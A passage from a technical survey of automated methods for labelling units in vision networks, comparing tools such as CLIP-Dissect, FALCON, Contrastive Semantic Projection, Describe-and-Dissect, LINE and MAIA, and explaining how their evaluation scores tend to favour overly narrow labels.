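Linear Explanations came first in both networks with either kind of rating, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The version tested uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so including SigLIP's estimates in the evaluation may favour it. It also chooses concepts for their correlation with the unit's activations, which is the measure the study uses. On human ratings alone, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either network (p = 0.06 and 0.43).

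*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version with fewer ratings, had the same top two. But it ranked MAIA third and INVERT fourth, so the order of the lower places is less reliable.

The researchers suggest that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did poorly partly because they focus on the strongest activations and produce labels too specific for weaker ones. This is plausible, but CLIP-Dissect also works from the top images and came second. Its list of single common words may have protected it from very narrow labels. The study reports only one correlation per label, not separate figures for precision and coverage, so it doesn't show how many of the low-scoring labels were too specific.

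Some labels were simply bad, such as the "Undetermined Selectivity" that MAIA sometimes returned, though for one unit MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best of the five labels. In these tests the methods used GPT-4o and a small Llama 3.1 model, so the results may not hold for the much stronger language models now available.

None of the methods did well in absolute terms. If activations were either on or off, a correlation of 0.21 for a rare concept would correspond to coverage and precision of about 21% each. The correlations are low partly because no single concept describes some units, such as a ResNet unit that responds to both trains and invertebrates. A few units in the vision transformer had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats.

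An automatic evaluation that uses only SigLIP was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label. *Beyond Top Activations* recommends the automatic version for researchers who can afford fewer than 100 ratings.

Human ratings may also favour simple labels, because most raters are not experts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between raters was 0.27 for the ResNet labels and 0.19 for the vision transformer's. On a set of clearer concepts, three of the researchers reached 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the paid raters. Someone who can't tell a thatch palm from other palms can still judge "palm" accurately but will misjudge "thatch palm", which lowers the narrower label's correlation even when it is right.

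## Contrasting images that narrow a label

Ratings and scores can expose a bad label only after a tool has chosen it. Many bad labels result from the images the tool used. If it used only a unit's top-activating images, the unit could be responding to anything that appears in all of them. For the spider-web unit described earlier, "spider" and "spider web" fit these images about equally well.

Images that could show which of the two labels is right are rare. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 photographs includes 100 with webs, which all activate the unit, and 120 of spiders without webs, which don't. A random sample of 30 inactive photographs has about a 7% chance of including at least one of those 120. Contrastive images are more likely to include them because the tool picks images that resemble the top-activating ones. A few such photographs can show that a spider alone doesn't activate the unit.

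### FALCON

Bouanani and colleagues trace the idea to FALCON, a tool that Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, built to describe units with short lists of words. It has three steps:

1. Crop the images that activate the unit strongly to the region responsible, and use CLIP to find the five best captions for each crop in a large collection of web captions.
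2. Score each word by how well the captions containing it match the crops, averaged over all the crops, and keep the high-scoring words.
3. Find images that barely activate this unit but activate the rest of the layer in a similar way. Extract words from these too, and delete them from the unit's list.

For one unit, the highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The low-activation images also produced "white" and "dog", so FALCON deleted those two, the most generic on the list. The rest describe a komondor, a dog breed with a corded coat.

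FALCON either deletes a term or keeps it, which Bouanani and colleagues consider brittle. If a unit responds to red cars and its low-activation images show cars of other colours, FALCON would delete "car" and keep "red", a label that is too generic.

In a study of 115 units, participants chose FALCON's words as the best description 86% of the time and MILAN's 13%. The design favoured FALCON, though, because participants had to pick the words that fitted the strongly activating images but not the low-activation ones, and FALCON uses the same criterion to delete words.

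FALCON also skips most units. It requires more than ten images with activations above a very high threshold, and only about 20% of units met this condition. The share varied from 0.7% in an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier to 26% in a network trained without labels. Some qualifying units still had no theme that people could recognise, so Kalibhat and colleagues turned to groups of units that are active together. When Kopf and colleagues tested FALCON on generated images, its labels for a ResNet-18 scored close to chance. But they had switched off the filter to get enough units, so many of the labels were for units that FALCON would normally skip.

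### Proposing labels from pairs of images

Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), the method of Bouanani and colleagues, labels single units and doesn't need such a filter. It first pairs each top-activating image with a contrastive one, which is the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, among those that activate the unit below its average activation. For a photograph of a spider on a web, the contrastive image might show a spider on a leaf.

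Next, a language model that accepts images proposes candidate labels from two three-by-three grids, one of top-activating images and one of their partners. It must name three concepts, each at most four words long, that are present in every image of the first grid and absent from the second. For comparison, Bouanani and colleagues also used an ordinary prompt, in which the model sees only the first grid and names what all its images share. A very broad word can satisfy the ordinary prompt, but it would usually fit the second grid too and so fail the contrastive one.

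They compared the prompts on 200 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations. With contrastive images, the labels became more varied, and their average length grew from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. Better evidence of improvement comes from using SigLIP to score how well each label fits each image. The correlation between these scores and the units' activations rose significantly for all but one of the language models tested. The largest gain was more than 18%, for a model with 38 billion parameters.

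One feature's top images showed women in many settings, but the ordinary prompt produced labels about what people were doing. Using contrastive images, mostly of men, produced labels that consistently referred to women.

### Subtracting what the images share

CSP then chooses among the candidates by extending SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues' method, which picks the text closest to the average CLIP vector of a unit's top-activating images. If most of the images contain a spider, the average points partly towards "spider".

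CSP removes some of this shared content before combining the vectors. Let $p$ be the CLIP vector of a top-activating image and $n$ that of its contrastive partner, both scaled to length 1. The adjusted vector is

$$v = p - \gamma \, (p \cdot n) \, n,$$

where $p \cdot n$ is the size of the part of $p$ that points in the direction of $n$. The strength $\gamma$ ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes that part completely. CSP adds up the adjusted vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and chooses the label whose text vector has the largest dot product with the total.

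Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the effect. Let the first stand for spiders and the second for webs. A photograph of a spider on a web is $p = (0.8, 0.6)$, and its partner, a spider on a leaf, is $n = (1, 0)$. Then $p \cdot n = 0.8$, and the adjusted vector is $(0.8(1-\gamma),\ 0.6)$. The scores below use the text vectors $(1, 0)$ for "spider" and $(0, 1)$ for "spider web".

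| Strength γ | Adjusted vector | "spider" | "spider web" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 |

The label changes from "spider" to "spider web" once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.25.

### Results on everyday photographs

Bouanani and colleagues tested CSP on units from a ResNet-50, a ResNet-101 and two sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations. They took the 200 units with the highest average activation from each, so the results may not hold for units that are rarely active. They used 30 pairs of images for each unit. The candidate labels were the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, either alone or with labels proposed by a language model.

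Their main measure is the unit's average activation on images generated from the chosen label, as a percentage of its highest activation on any probing image. They also calculated inverse AUC, comparing the generated images with random photographs, and the correlation score on real photographs. The table gives averages over the four sets of units. "Added labels" are those that the language model proposed from contrastive pairs.

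| Method | Activation, class names only | Activation, with added labels | Inverse AUC, class names only | Correlation, class names only | Correlation, with added labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 40.9% | 45.0% | 0.87 | 0.242 | 0.257 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 39.5% | 44.1% | 0.85 | 0.244 | 0.258 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 42.5% | 0.84 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 40.1% | 0.87 | 0.276 | 0.283 |
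| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 39.6% | 0.81 | 0.233 | 0.248 |

At full strength, CSP's labels produced higher activations than those of CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens and Linear Explanations in all four sets of units. With class names only, its lead over each method was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The gains were largest for the ResNet-50 and one of the autoencoders.

Weighting images by their activation doesn't explain the gain over SemanticLens. On the ResNet-50, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1 while keeping the weighting increased activation from 28.6% to 34.4%. When Bouanani and colleagues instead simply subtracted each label's similarity to the same contrastive images from its similarity to the top-activating ones, activation reached only 29.6%, possibly because plain subtraction removes too much. In the two-dimensional example, $p - n$ is $(-0.2, 0.6)$, so a label would score lower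 for any resemblance to the contrastive image, even a correct one.

Contrast contributed less to the added labels. Labels proposed from top-activating images alone raised activation by an average of 8% across the methods, and labels proposed from contrastive pairs raised it by 10%, so most of the gain came from having candidate labels written for the units, with or without contrast.

The spider-web unit is the clearest success. With class names only, the other methods chose labels such as "spider" and "garden spider", which barely fit, since images generated from them activated the unit only weakly. CSP chose "spider web", and images of webs activated the unit strongly. The contrastive images showed spiders and insects without webs.

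For the palm unit mentioned earlier, CSP gave the label "thatch palm", Linear Explanations gave "palm" and SemanticLens gave "resort area". The contrastive images helped CSP disregard the outdoor scenery.

Contrast can also lead to a broader label. A ResNet-101 unit responds to landscapes with many trees, and its contrastive images show other landscapes, such as grass, mountains and snow. When the labels added to CSP came from top-activating images alone, it selected "cedar of Lebanon", and generated images of these cedars activated the unit at 7% of its maximum. When the added labels came from contrastive pairs, it selected "natural forest setting", which reached 25%. SemanticLens's even broader label, "outdoor scene", reached 13%. For another unit, using contrastive pairs changed CSP's label from "rink" to "indoor activities" and raised activation from 2% to 13%.

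### Removing too much

The subtraction can remove too much. Methods without contrastive images correctly labelled an autoencoder feature for elephants "elephant", but CSP at full strength labelled it "elephant tree", which is a plant. The contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat, so the subtraction removed most of what CLIP associates with animals. Bouanani and colleagues call this *over-projection*.

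The earlier vectors can also illustrate this error. Let the first dimension now represent large wild animals and the second whatever distinguishes elephants from the others. An elephant photograph is again $(0.8, 0.6)$, and its partner, a photograph of a different animal, is $(1, 0)$. The text vector for "elephant" is also $(0.8, 0.6)$. Suppose the vector for "elephant tree" is $(0, 1)$, because the phrase contains the word "elephant" but doesn't refer to the animal. "Elephant tree" scores 0.60 at every subtraction strength. "Elephant" scores 1.00 with no subtraction, 0.68 at half strength, and 0.36 at full strength, so full subtraction selects the wrong label.

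The image vectors in this example are identical to those in the spider example, so they can't be used to tell whether the shared part is a distraction, like the spider, or part of the concept, like the animal. The right strength therefore differs between units.

At half strength, CSP labelled the real feature "African elephant". This label is sensible but narrower than the original "elephant", and it would be too specific if the feature also responds to Asian elephants.

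Over-projection can also make a label too generic. Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a unit for cats in cartons whose contrastive images show cats elsewhere. Removing the cat leaves "carton", which describes empty cartons too. A dataset may also lack good contrastive images. If every spider in it sits on a web, the nearest inactive image will show something else, and the comparison won't separate spiders from webs.

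### Skin lesions

Full strength did worst where the paired images were most alike. Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 autoencoder features from a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions, using about 25,000 medical photographs and 16 pairs per feature. The basic candidate labels were eight diagnoses, and GPT-5.2 proposed more from either top-activating images alone or contrastive pairs. Without a suitable image generator, they could report only the correlation score, using a vision-language model trained for dermatology.

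| Method | Diagnoses only | With labels from top images | With labels from contrastive pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.253 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.216 |
| SemanticLens | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.185 |

The average similarity between a feature's top-activating and contrastive images was 0.96. For a pair that similar, full subtraction leaves a vector only 28% as long as the original, so small accidental differences between the photographs can determine the label. Subtracting at half strength did better in every column and had the best score overall. But its lead over CLIP-Dissect is 0.024, and each score has a standard error of about 0.022, so the lead could be due to chance.

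The contrastive pairs helped with proposing labels more than they had for everyday photographs. Averaged over the five rows, the correlation was 0.165 for diagnoses only, 0.183 for labels from top images, and 0.217 for labels from contrastive pairs.

Contrastive pairs led to different kinds of correction for two features. For one, every method selected "hair shafts present" from the first set of added labels, but CSP and SemanticLens selected the narrower "dense scalp hairs" when given labels from contrastive pairs. For the other, several methods selected "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. The contrastive photographs were taken the same way, and CSP selected "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

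### How much of the gain comes from rewarding narrow labels

Like the other tests on generated images, measuring activation favours narrow labels. The earlier hypothetical unit responds to poodles at 9, other dogs at 5 and other animals at 2. If the generated images contain these groups in the same proportions as the dataset, "poodle" scores 100%, "dog" 63% and "animal" 30%. A method could therefore improve its score by choosing labels that are too specific.

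CSP's advantage is much smaller on the correlation score, which penalises both overly generic and overly specific labels. With class names only, CSP at full strength beats SemanticLens by 14% on activation but by 4% on correlation, and its lead over CLIP-Dissect falls from 6% to 2%. It beats Linear Explanations by 10% on activation but trails it by 12% on correlation. Percentages aren't strictly comparable between such different scores, but the change in ranking doesn't depend on them.

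Much of CSP's lead on generated images therefore probably reflects what that test rewards, but some of the improvement over SemanticLens seems real. Correlation rose slightly in all four sets of units, whereas it should have fallen if CSP had merely replaced good labels with narrower ones. Corrections like "spider" to "spider web" would raise correlation.

Going from half to full subtraction strength also made labels better at exciting the units without making them better descriptions overall. Average activation rose from 39.5% to 40.9%, while correlation fell slightly, from 0.244 to 0.242. For the ResNet-50, however, full strength was better on both measures.

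Linear Explanations has an advantage on the correlation score, so its lead doesn't prove that people would find its labels more accurate. But the two kinds of test do measure different things. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the scores of LINE's labels on generated images were only weakly related to their correlation scores.

This objection applies less to the evidence for contrastive prompting. Its gains in the first experiment and in the skin-lesion study were in correlation, so a bias towards narrow labels in tests on generated images can't explain them. For everyday photographs, however, the gain nearly disappeared once a method could choose among all the candidates. CSP's correlation was 0.253 with added labels from top-activating images and 0.257 with those from contrastive pairs. For Linear Explanations, the corresponding figures were 0.284 and 0.283. A long list of class names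 often contains a label about as good as the one from contrastive prompting.

CSP can also leave out the images that would show a label to be too specific. The hypothetical dog unit's 30 top-activating images are all poodles. Its average activation is 0.41, so its contrastive images can only be photographs without animals. Photographs of other dogs would show that "poodle" is too specific, but their activation of 5 is too low for the top-activating set and too high for the contrastive set, so CSP never uses them.

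The same gap affects the palm unit. Its contrastive images can rule out "resort area", but they can't show whether "palm" or "thatch palm" is the better label if other palms activate the unit moderately. Choosing between those two labels would require testing the unit on photographs of other palms.

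## Language models that rewrite and broaden labels

If a unit responds to all palms, more test images might only yield more narrow labels, such as "thatch palm" and "date palm", when the right label is the concept they share. Language models can propose that concept because they encode how words are related. Describe-and-Dissect and LINE use language models this way. But both tools then use generated images to choose among the proposals, which tends to favour narrow labels, so they may not choose the broader concept.

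### Describe-and-Dissect

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* introduces Describe-and-Dissect, which has three steps:

1. Crop the top-activating images to the regions where the unit is most active, and add the crops to the probing dataset.
2. Caption the images and crops that activate the unit most, using an image-captioning model. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, simplifies the captions and writes five candidate labels that summarise what most of them have in common.
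3. Generate ten images of each candidate. Choose the label by how strongly these images activate the unit and how closely they resemble the original ones.

The summary in step 2 makes labels broader. When the researchers left it out, the candidate labels were captions of single images. One unit was labelled "pile of oranges", which fitted only one of its images and missed the colour orange that the images shared.

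Step 3 can make labels narrower again. It changed one unit's label from "visual elements" to "colorful festive settings". Across 200 units, it raised the average human rating from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5. The activation part of the score uses only the five best of each candidate's ten images, so a broad label can score well even if half of its images don't activate the unit.

Some labels are still too generic. When a unit has no clear theme, the tool uses phrases like "patterned items". Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to cropping, because a crop can be hard to recognise and lead to vague descriptions such as "various perched creatures". One example in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* partly supports this explanation. The unit's crops suggested only "blue", and the whole images were needed to reveal an aquatic theme.

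Crowd workers rated Describe-and-Dissect's labels for a ResNet-50 at 4.15 on average, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect's, and chose them as the best of four 51% of the time. However, the workers saw only the ten most strongly activating images, so their ratings can't show whether a label is too generic. Comparing labels with human descriptions of hidden units was even less informative. Labelling every unit "depictions" scored higher on average than Describe-and-Dissect, MILAN or CLIP-Dissect on all three measures of text similarity. The researchers think this is because people describe the same unit so differently that a generic word comes closest to all the descriptions.

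### How LINE searches for a label

LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, keeps a scoreboard of concepts for each unit:

1. Measure the unit's activation on 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Put the five highest-scoring class names and five random ones on the scoreboard.
2. Show the scoreboard to a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ask for one new concept that generalises or combines the high-scoring ones.
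3. Generate five images of the new concept and add it to the scoreboard. Its score is the unit's mean activation on these images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Show the model the three best concepts, ask what they have in common, and score the answer in the same way.

The tool also scores the starting class names on generated images, and the concept with the highest score becomes the label.

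Step 5 is meant to correct labels that are too specific. In one of the prompt's examples, "lava", "eruption" and "ash" lead to "volcano". However, the prompt also includes an instruction to prefer a specific label to a broad or vague one, which discourages answers like "object" but also works against the purpose of the step.

### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

Zaigrajew and colleagues give the full record of one search, for unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The search covered these concepts, among others.

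| Round | Concept | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | pool table | 0.88 |
| start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" is broader than "dumbbell" and scored twice as high, so the search can find a more general concept. Every later proposal was about weights or bars, and two repeated concepts already on the scoreboard. None returned to pool tables, although "pool table" still had the second-highest score. If the unit responds to both weightlifting and pool tables, "weightlifting" covers only part of what activates it.

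The summary failed for a different reason. The model was prompted to identify what the high-scoring concepts share that the low-scoring ones lack, but it received only the top three. It therefore treated the third, "dumbbell", as low-scoring and answered that weightlifting and pool both involve a table. In their introduction, the researchers give "physical exercise" as an example of a broader concept that this step could suggest, but the search never tested it.

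### How often the summary wins

About three-quarters of units kept an ImageNet class name as their label, and many of these names are narrow, such as individual dog breeds. When the researchers started from a random tenth of the class names, the language model proposed up to 58% of the winning labels. Inverse AUC on generated images fell by at most 0.06, but mean activation difference (MAD) fell by 21% to 34%, depending on the network.

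In a longer test with 20 rounds, the summary step supplied only about 4% of the final labels. The step comes last and only adds one entry to the scoreboard, so removing it would leave the other labels unchanged. The neurons in the 4% would get the next-best concept instead, at a lower score.

The examples below, from different units, show summaries that lost.

| Winning label | Score | Summary | Score |
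| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| great grey owl | 4.79 | bird of prey | 3.13 |
| American coot | 3.22 | bird | 0.95 |
| hare | 1.25 | mammal | 0.69 |
| ptarmigan | 2.91 | bird | 2.80 |

"Bird" seems much too generic for the coot unit, but "waterfowl" scored 2.89, so the best label may lie between the two. For the ptarmigan unit, the difference of 0.11 comes from five images of each concept and could easily be due to chance.

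The label "great grey owl" is probably too specific, because "bald eagle" scored 4.29 for the same unit. INVERT labelled the unit "bird of prey". Both that label and "great grey owl" had an inverse AUC of 0.99 on generated images, so this measure is no basis for preferring the narrower label.

### Why mean activation favours narrow labels

The mean activation for a general concept is an average over its kinds. If a share $p_i$ of the images of concept $c$ show kind $i$, and the unit's mean activation on that kind is $m_i$, then

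$$s(c) = \sum_i p_i m_i \le \max_i m_i.$$

With exact measurements, a general label can therefore never score higher than the highest-scoring kind it covers. The two tie only if the unit responds equally to every kind in the images.

Suppose a unit responds to the birds of prey among 10,000 photographs. Its activation is 5 on the 40 owls, 4 on the 160 other birds of prey, and 0 on everything else, including 800 other birds.

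| Label | Mean activation | Coverage | Precision | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| owl | 5.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| bird of prey | 4.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| bird | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

"Bird of prey" describes exactly the photographs that activate the unit, but LINE would choose "owl", which describes only a fifth of them. Even if the unit responded equally to all birds of prey, LINE would choose the general label only if it scored higher than every specific kind on the scoreboard. With five kinds on the scoreboard and only random variation between the generated images, that would happen one time in six.

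Broader labels sometimes score higher than narrower ones. "Winter sports" beat "snowmobile" for one unit, and "chameleon" beat "African chameleon" for another. This can happen if the search never proposes the specific kind that activates the unit most strongly, or if the image generator happens to draw the general concept in a way that activates the unit well.

Zaigrajew and colleagues chose mean activation partly because inverse AUC often reaches its maximum for several labels, so it can't rank them. Mean activation can, but it ranks the narrower label higher, as with "owl" and "bird of prey".

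### LINE's results

The researchers compared LINE with three other tools on 100 units from each of four ResNets and two vision transformers. They limited INVERT to one concept per label. Inverse AUC and MAD are CoSy's scores on generated images, and the correlation is the SigLIP-based score on real photographs.

| Method | Inverse AUC | MAD | Correlation | Correlation, Places365 ResNet-18 | Correlation, Places365 ResNet-50 |
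| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 | 0.064 | 0.057 |

LINE led on both scores for generated images in every network, and it had the highest correlation overall. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore argue that LINE's labels fit the whole range of activations, not just the strongest.

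The evidence for that is weaker than the overall figures suggest. Describe-and-Dissect had higher correlations in both networks trained on Places365, and a bug in its software affected its results on the two transformers. On the four ResNets alone, its average correlation was 0.058 and LINE's was 0.056, although LINE was far ahead on inverse AUC, at 0.95 compared with 0.83. Broader labels might explain why Describe-and-Dissect did well on Places365, or LINE may suit networks trained on scenes less well because it starts from the names of objects.

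The researchers also tested the method without the language model's rewriting. Choosing the best concept from the starting scoreboard gave an inverse AUC of 0.90, a MAD of 3.01 and a correlation of 0.045. Rewriting therefore raised MAD by 23% but the correlation by only 0.002. In three of the six networks, the unrewritten class names had the higher correlation. These results would be expected if much of the search goes into finding stronger triggers instead of better descriptions. The researchers suggest that future versions use a search score closer to correlation.

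Some of LINE's lead on generated images also comes from using the same image generator as the test. With a different generator, LINE's inverse AUC fell to 0.93 and its MAD to 3.41, while its correlation stayed almost the same. It still scored ahead of the other tools on inverse AUC and MAD.

Listing several concepts for a unit helped more than rewriting one. When the researchers joined each unit's three best concepts with "AND", the average correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.072, and inverse AUC rose to 0.96. The best concept by itself may therefore be too specific for many units. The researchers didn't make this their main method because the combined descriptions can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

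### Comparing a concept with its siblings

A score could account for breadth by also testing concepts just outside the label. Hoang and colleagues check finished labels this way. A language model names a broader category for the concept, then lists five siblings, which are other members of that category. For "golden retriever", the siblings would be other dog breeds. An image generator then makes 50 images of the concept and 50 of its siblings. The score is the chance that an image of the concept activates the unit more than an image of a sibling does.

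If a unit responds equally to all dogs, "golden retriever" scores only about 0.5, because other breeds activate it just as much. The correct label, "dog", would be compared with siblings such as cats and horses and would score close to 1. Ordinary tests on generated images miss this error because few of the control photographs show other dogs.

The chance to broaden the label isn't enough to correct it in the bird-of-prey example, because the unit always activates more for owls than for hawks and eagles. Subtracting the mean activation for a label's siblings from the mean for the label itself would work. "Owl" would score 5 − 4 = 1, "bird" 0.84 and "bird of prey" 4.2, so the correct label, "bird of prey", would score highest.

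Both versions depend on the language model choosing suitable siblings. Hoang and colleagues found that the model could list "rectangles" as a sibling of "lines", although rectangles contain lines. For "red sedans", it tended to give "cars" as the broader category instead of sedans of a particular colour.

### Instructions about breadth

A labelling model's prompt can also influence how broad its labels are. Describe-and-Dissect asks for a summary of most of the captions, which permits loose labels, but many other prompts encourage specific ones. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives the model up to five top-activating samples and asks for one short sentence that is specific and doesn't hedge. If all five samples showed poodles, a model following this prompt would be unlikely to answer "dog".

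Hoang and colleagues tried to prevent overly abstract answers, such as "a variety of objects in different settings", by listing ones from early trials in the prompt as bad examples. This reduced the problem only somewhat. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, the units for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads still all got the label "sharks".

A concrete label can still cover a wide range of images. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, prompts a language model to describe visible features, such as "a thin curved metallic edge", instead of abstract categories like "a tool". It also prompts the model to identify which changes to the image don't matter. One resulting description is of a dark object on a pale background, and it states explicitly that the object can be anything.

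Language-model agents can test the breadth of a label themselves. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, in which a language model writes short programs to run experiments on a unit. It usually starts from the 15 images that activate the unit most, then generates or edits others to test its ideas. In one experiment it compared bow ties on a pet and on a child, which can show whether a label should mention the wearer. The agent returns a longer description followed by a short label, so the description can include exceptions that the label omits.

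The researchers also built 85 artificial units with known functions. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, such as "trains OR instruments", and some to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. These units could reveal whether a label is too broad or too narrow, but the main evaluation doesn't measure this directly. It matches each label to the seven image prompts that fit it best and measures the unit's average activation on the resulting images. The label "trains" would score well on this test even for the unit that also responds to instruments.

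*AnyBottle* names units with OpenMAIA, an open-source version of MAIA, and prompts it to give all of a unit's concepts, joined by "OR". The agent can run up to 25 rounds of experiments and returns a label, a description and a confidence score. The instruction should help with units that respond to unrelated things, but its effect on how broad the labels are seems largely unmeasured, as with the other prompts. The closest evidence is the crowdsourced study in *Beyond Top Activations*, where MAIA's labels had lower correlations than CLIP-Dissect's single words.

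MAIA is also expensive to run on a whole layer. In that study, labelling 100 units cost about $65 for the ResNet-50 and $116 for the vision transformer, including repeat runs for the units that got no description the first time (roughly 10 in the ResNet-50 and 20 in the transformer). *AnyBottle* reduces the cost by selecting the few dozen features that a classifier needs and naming only those, but still recommends that a person check each name.
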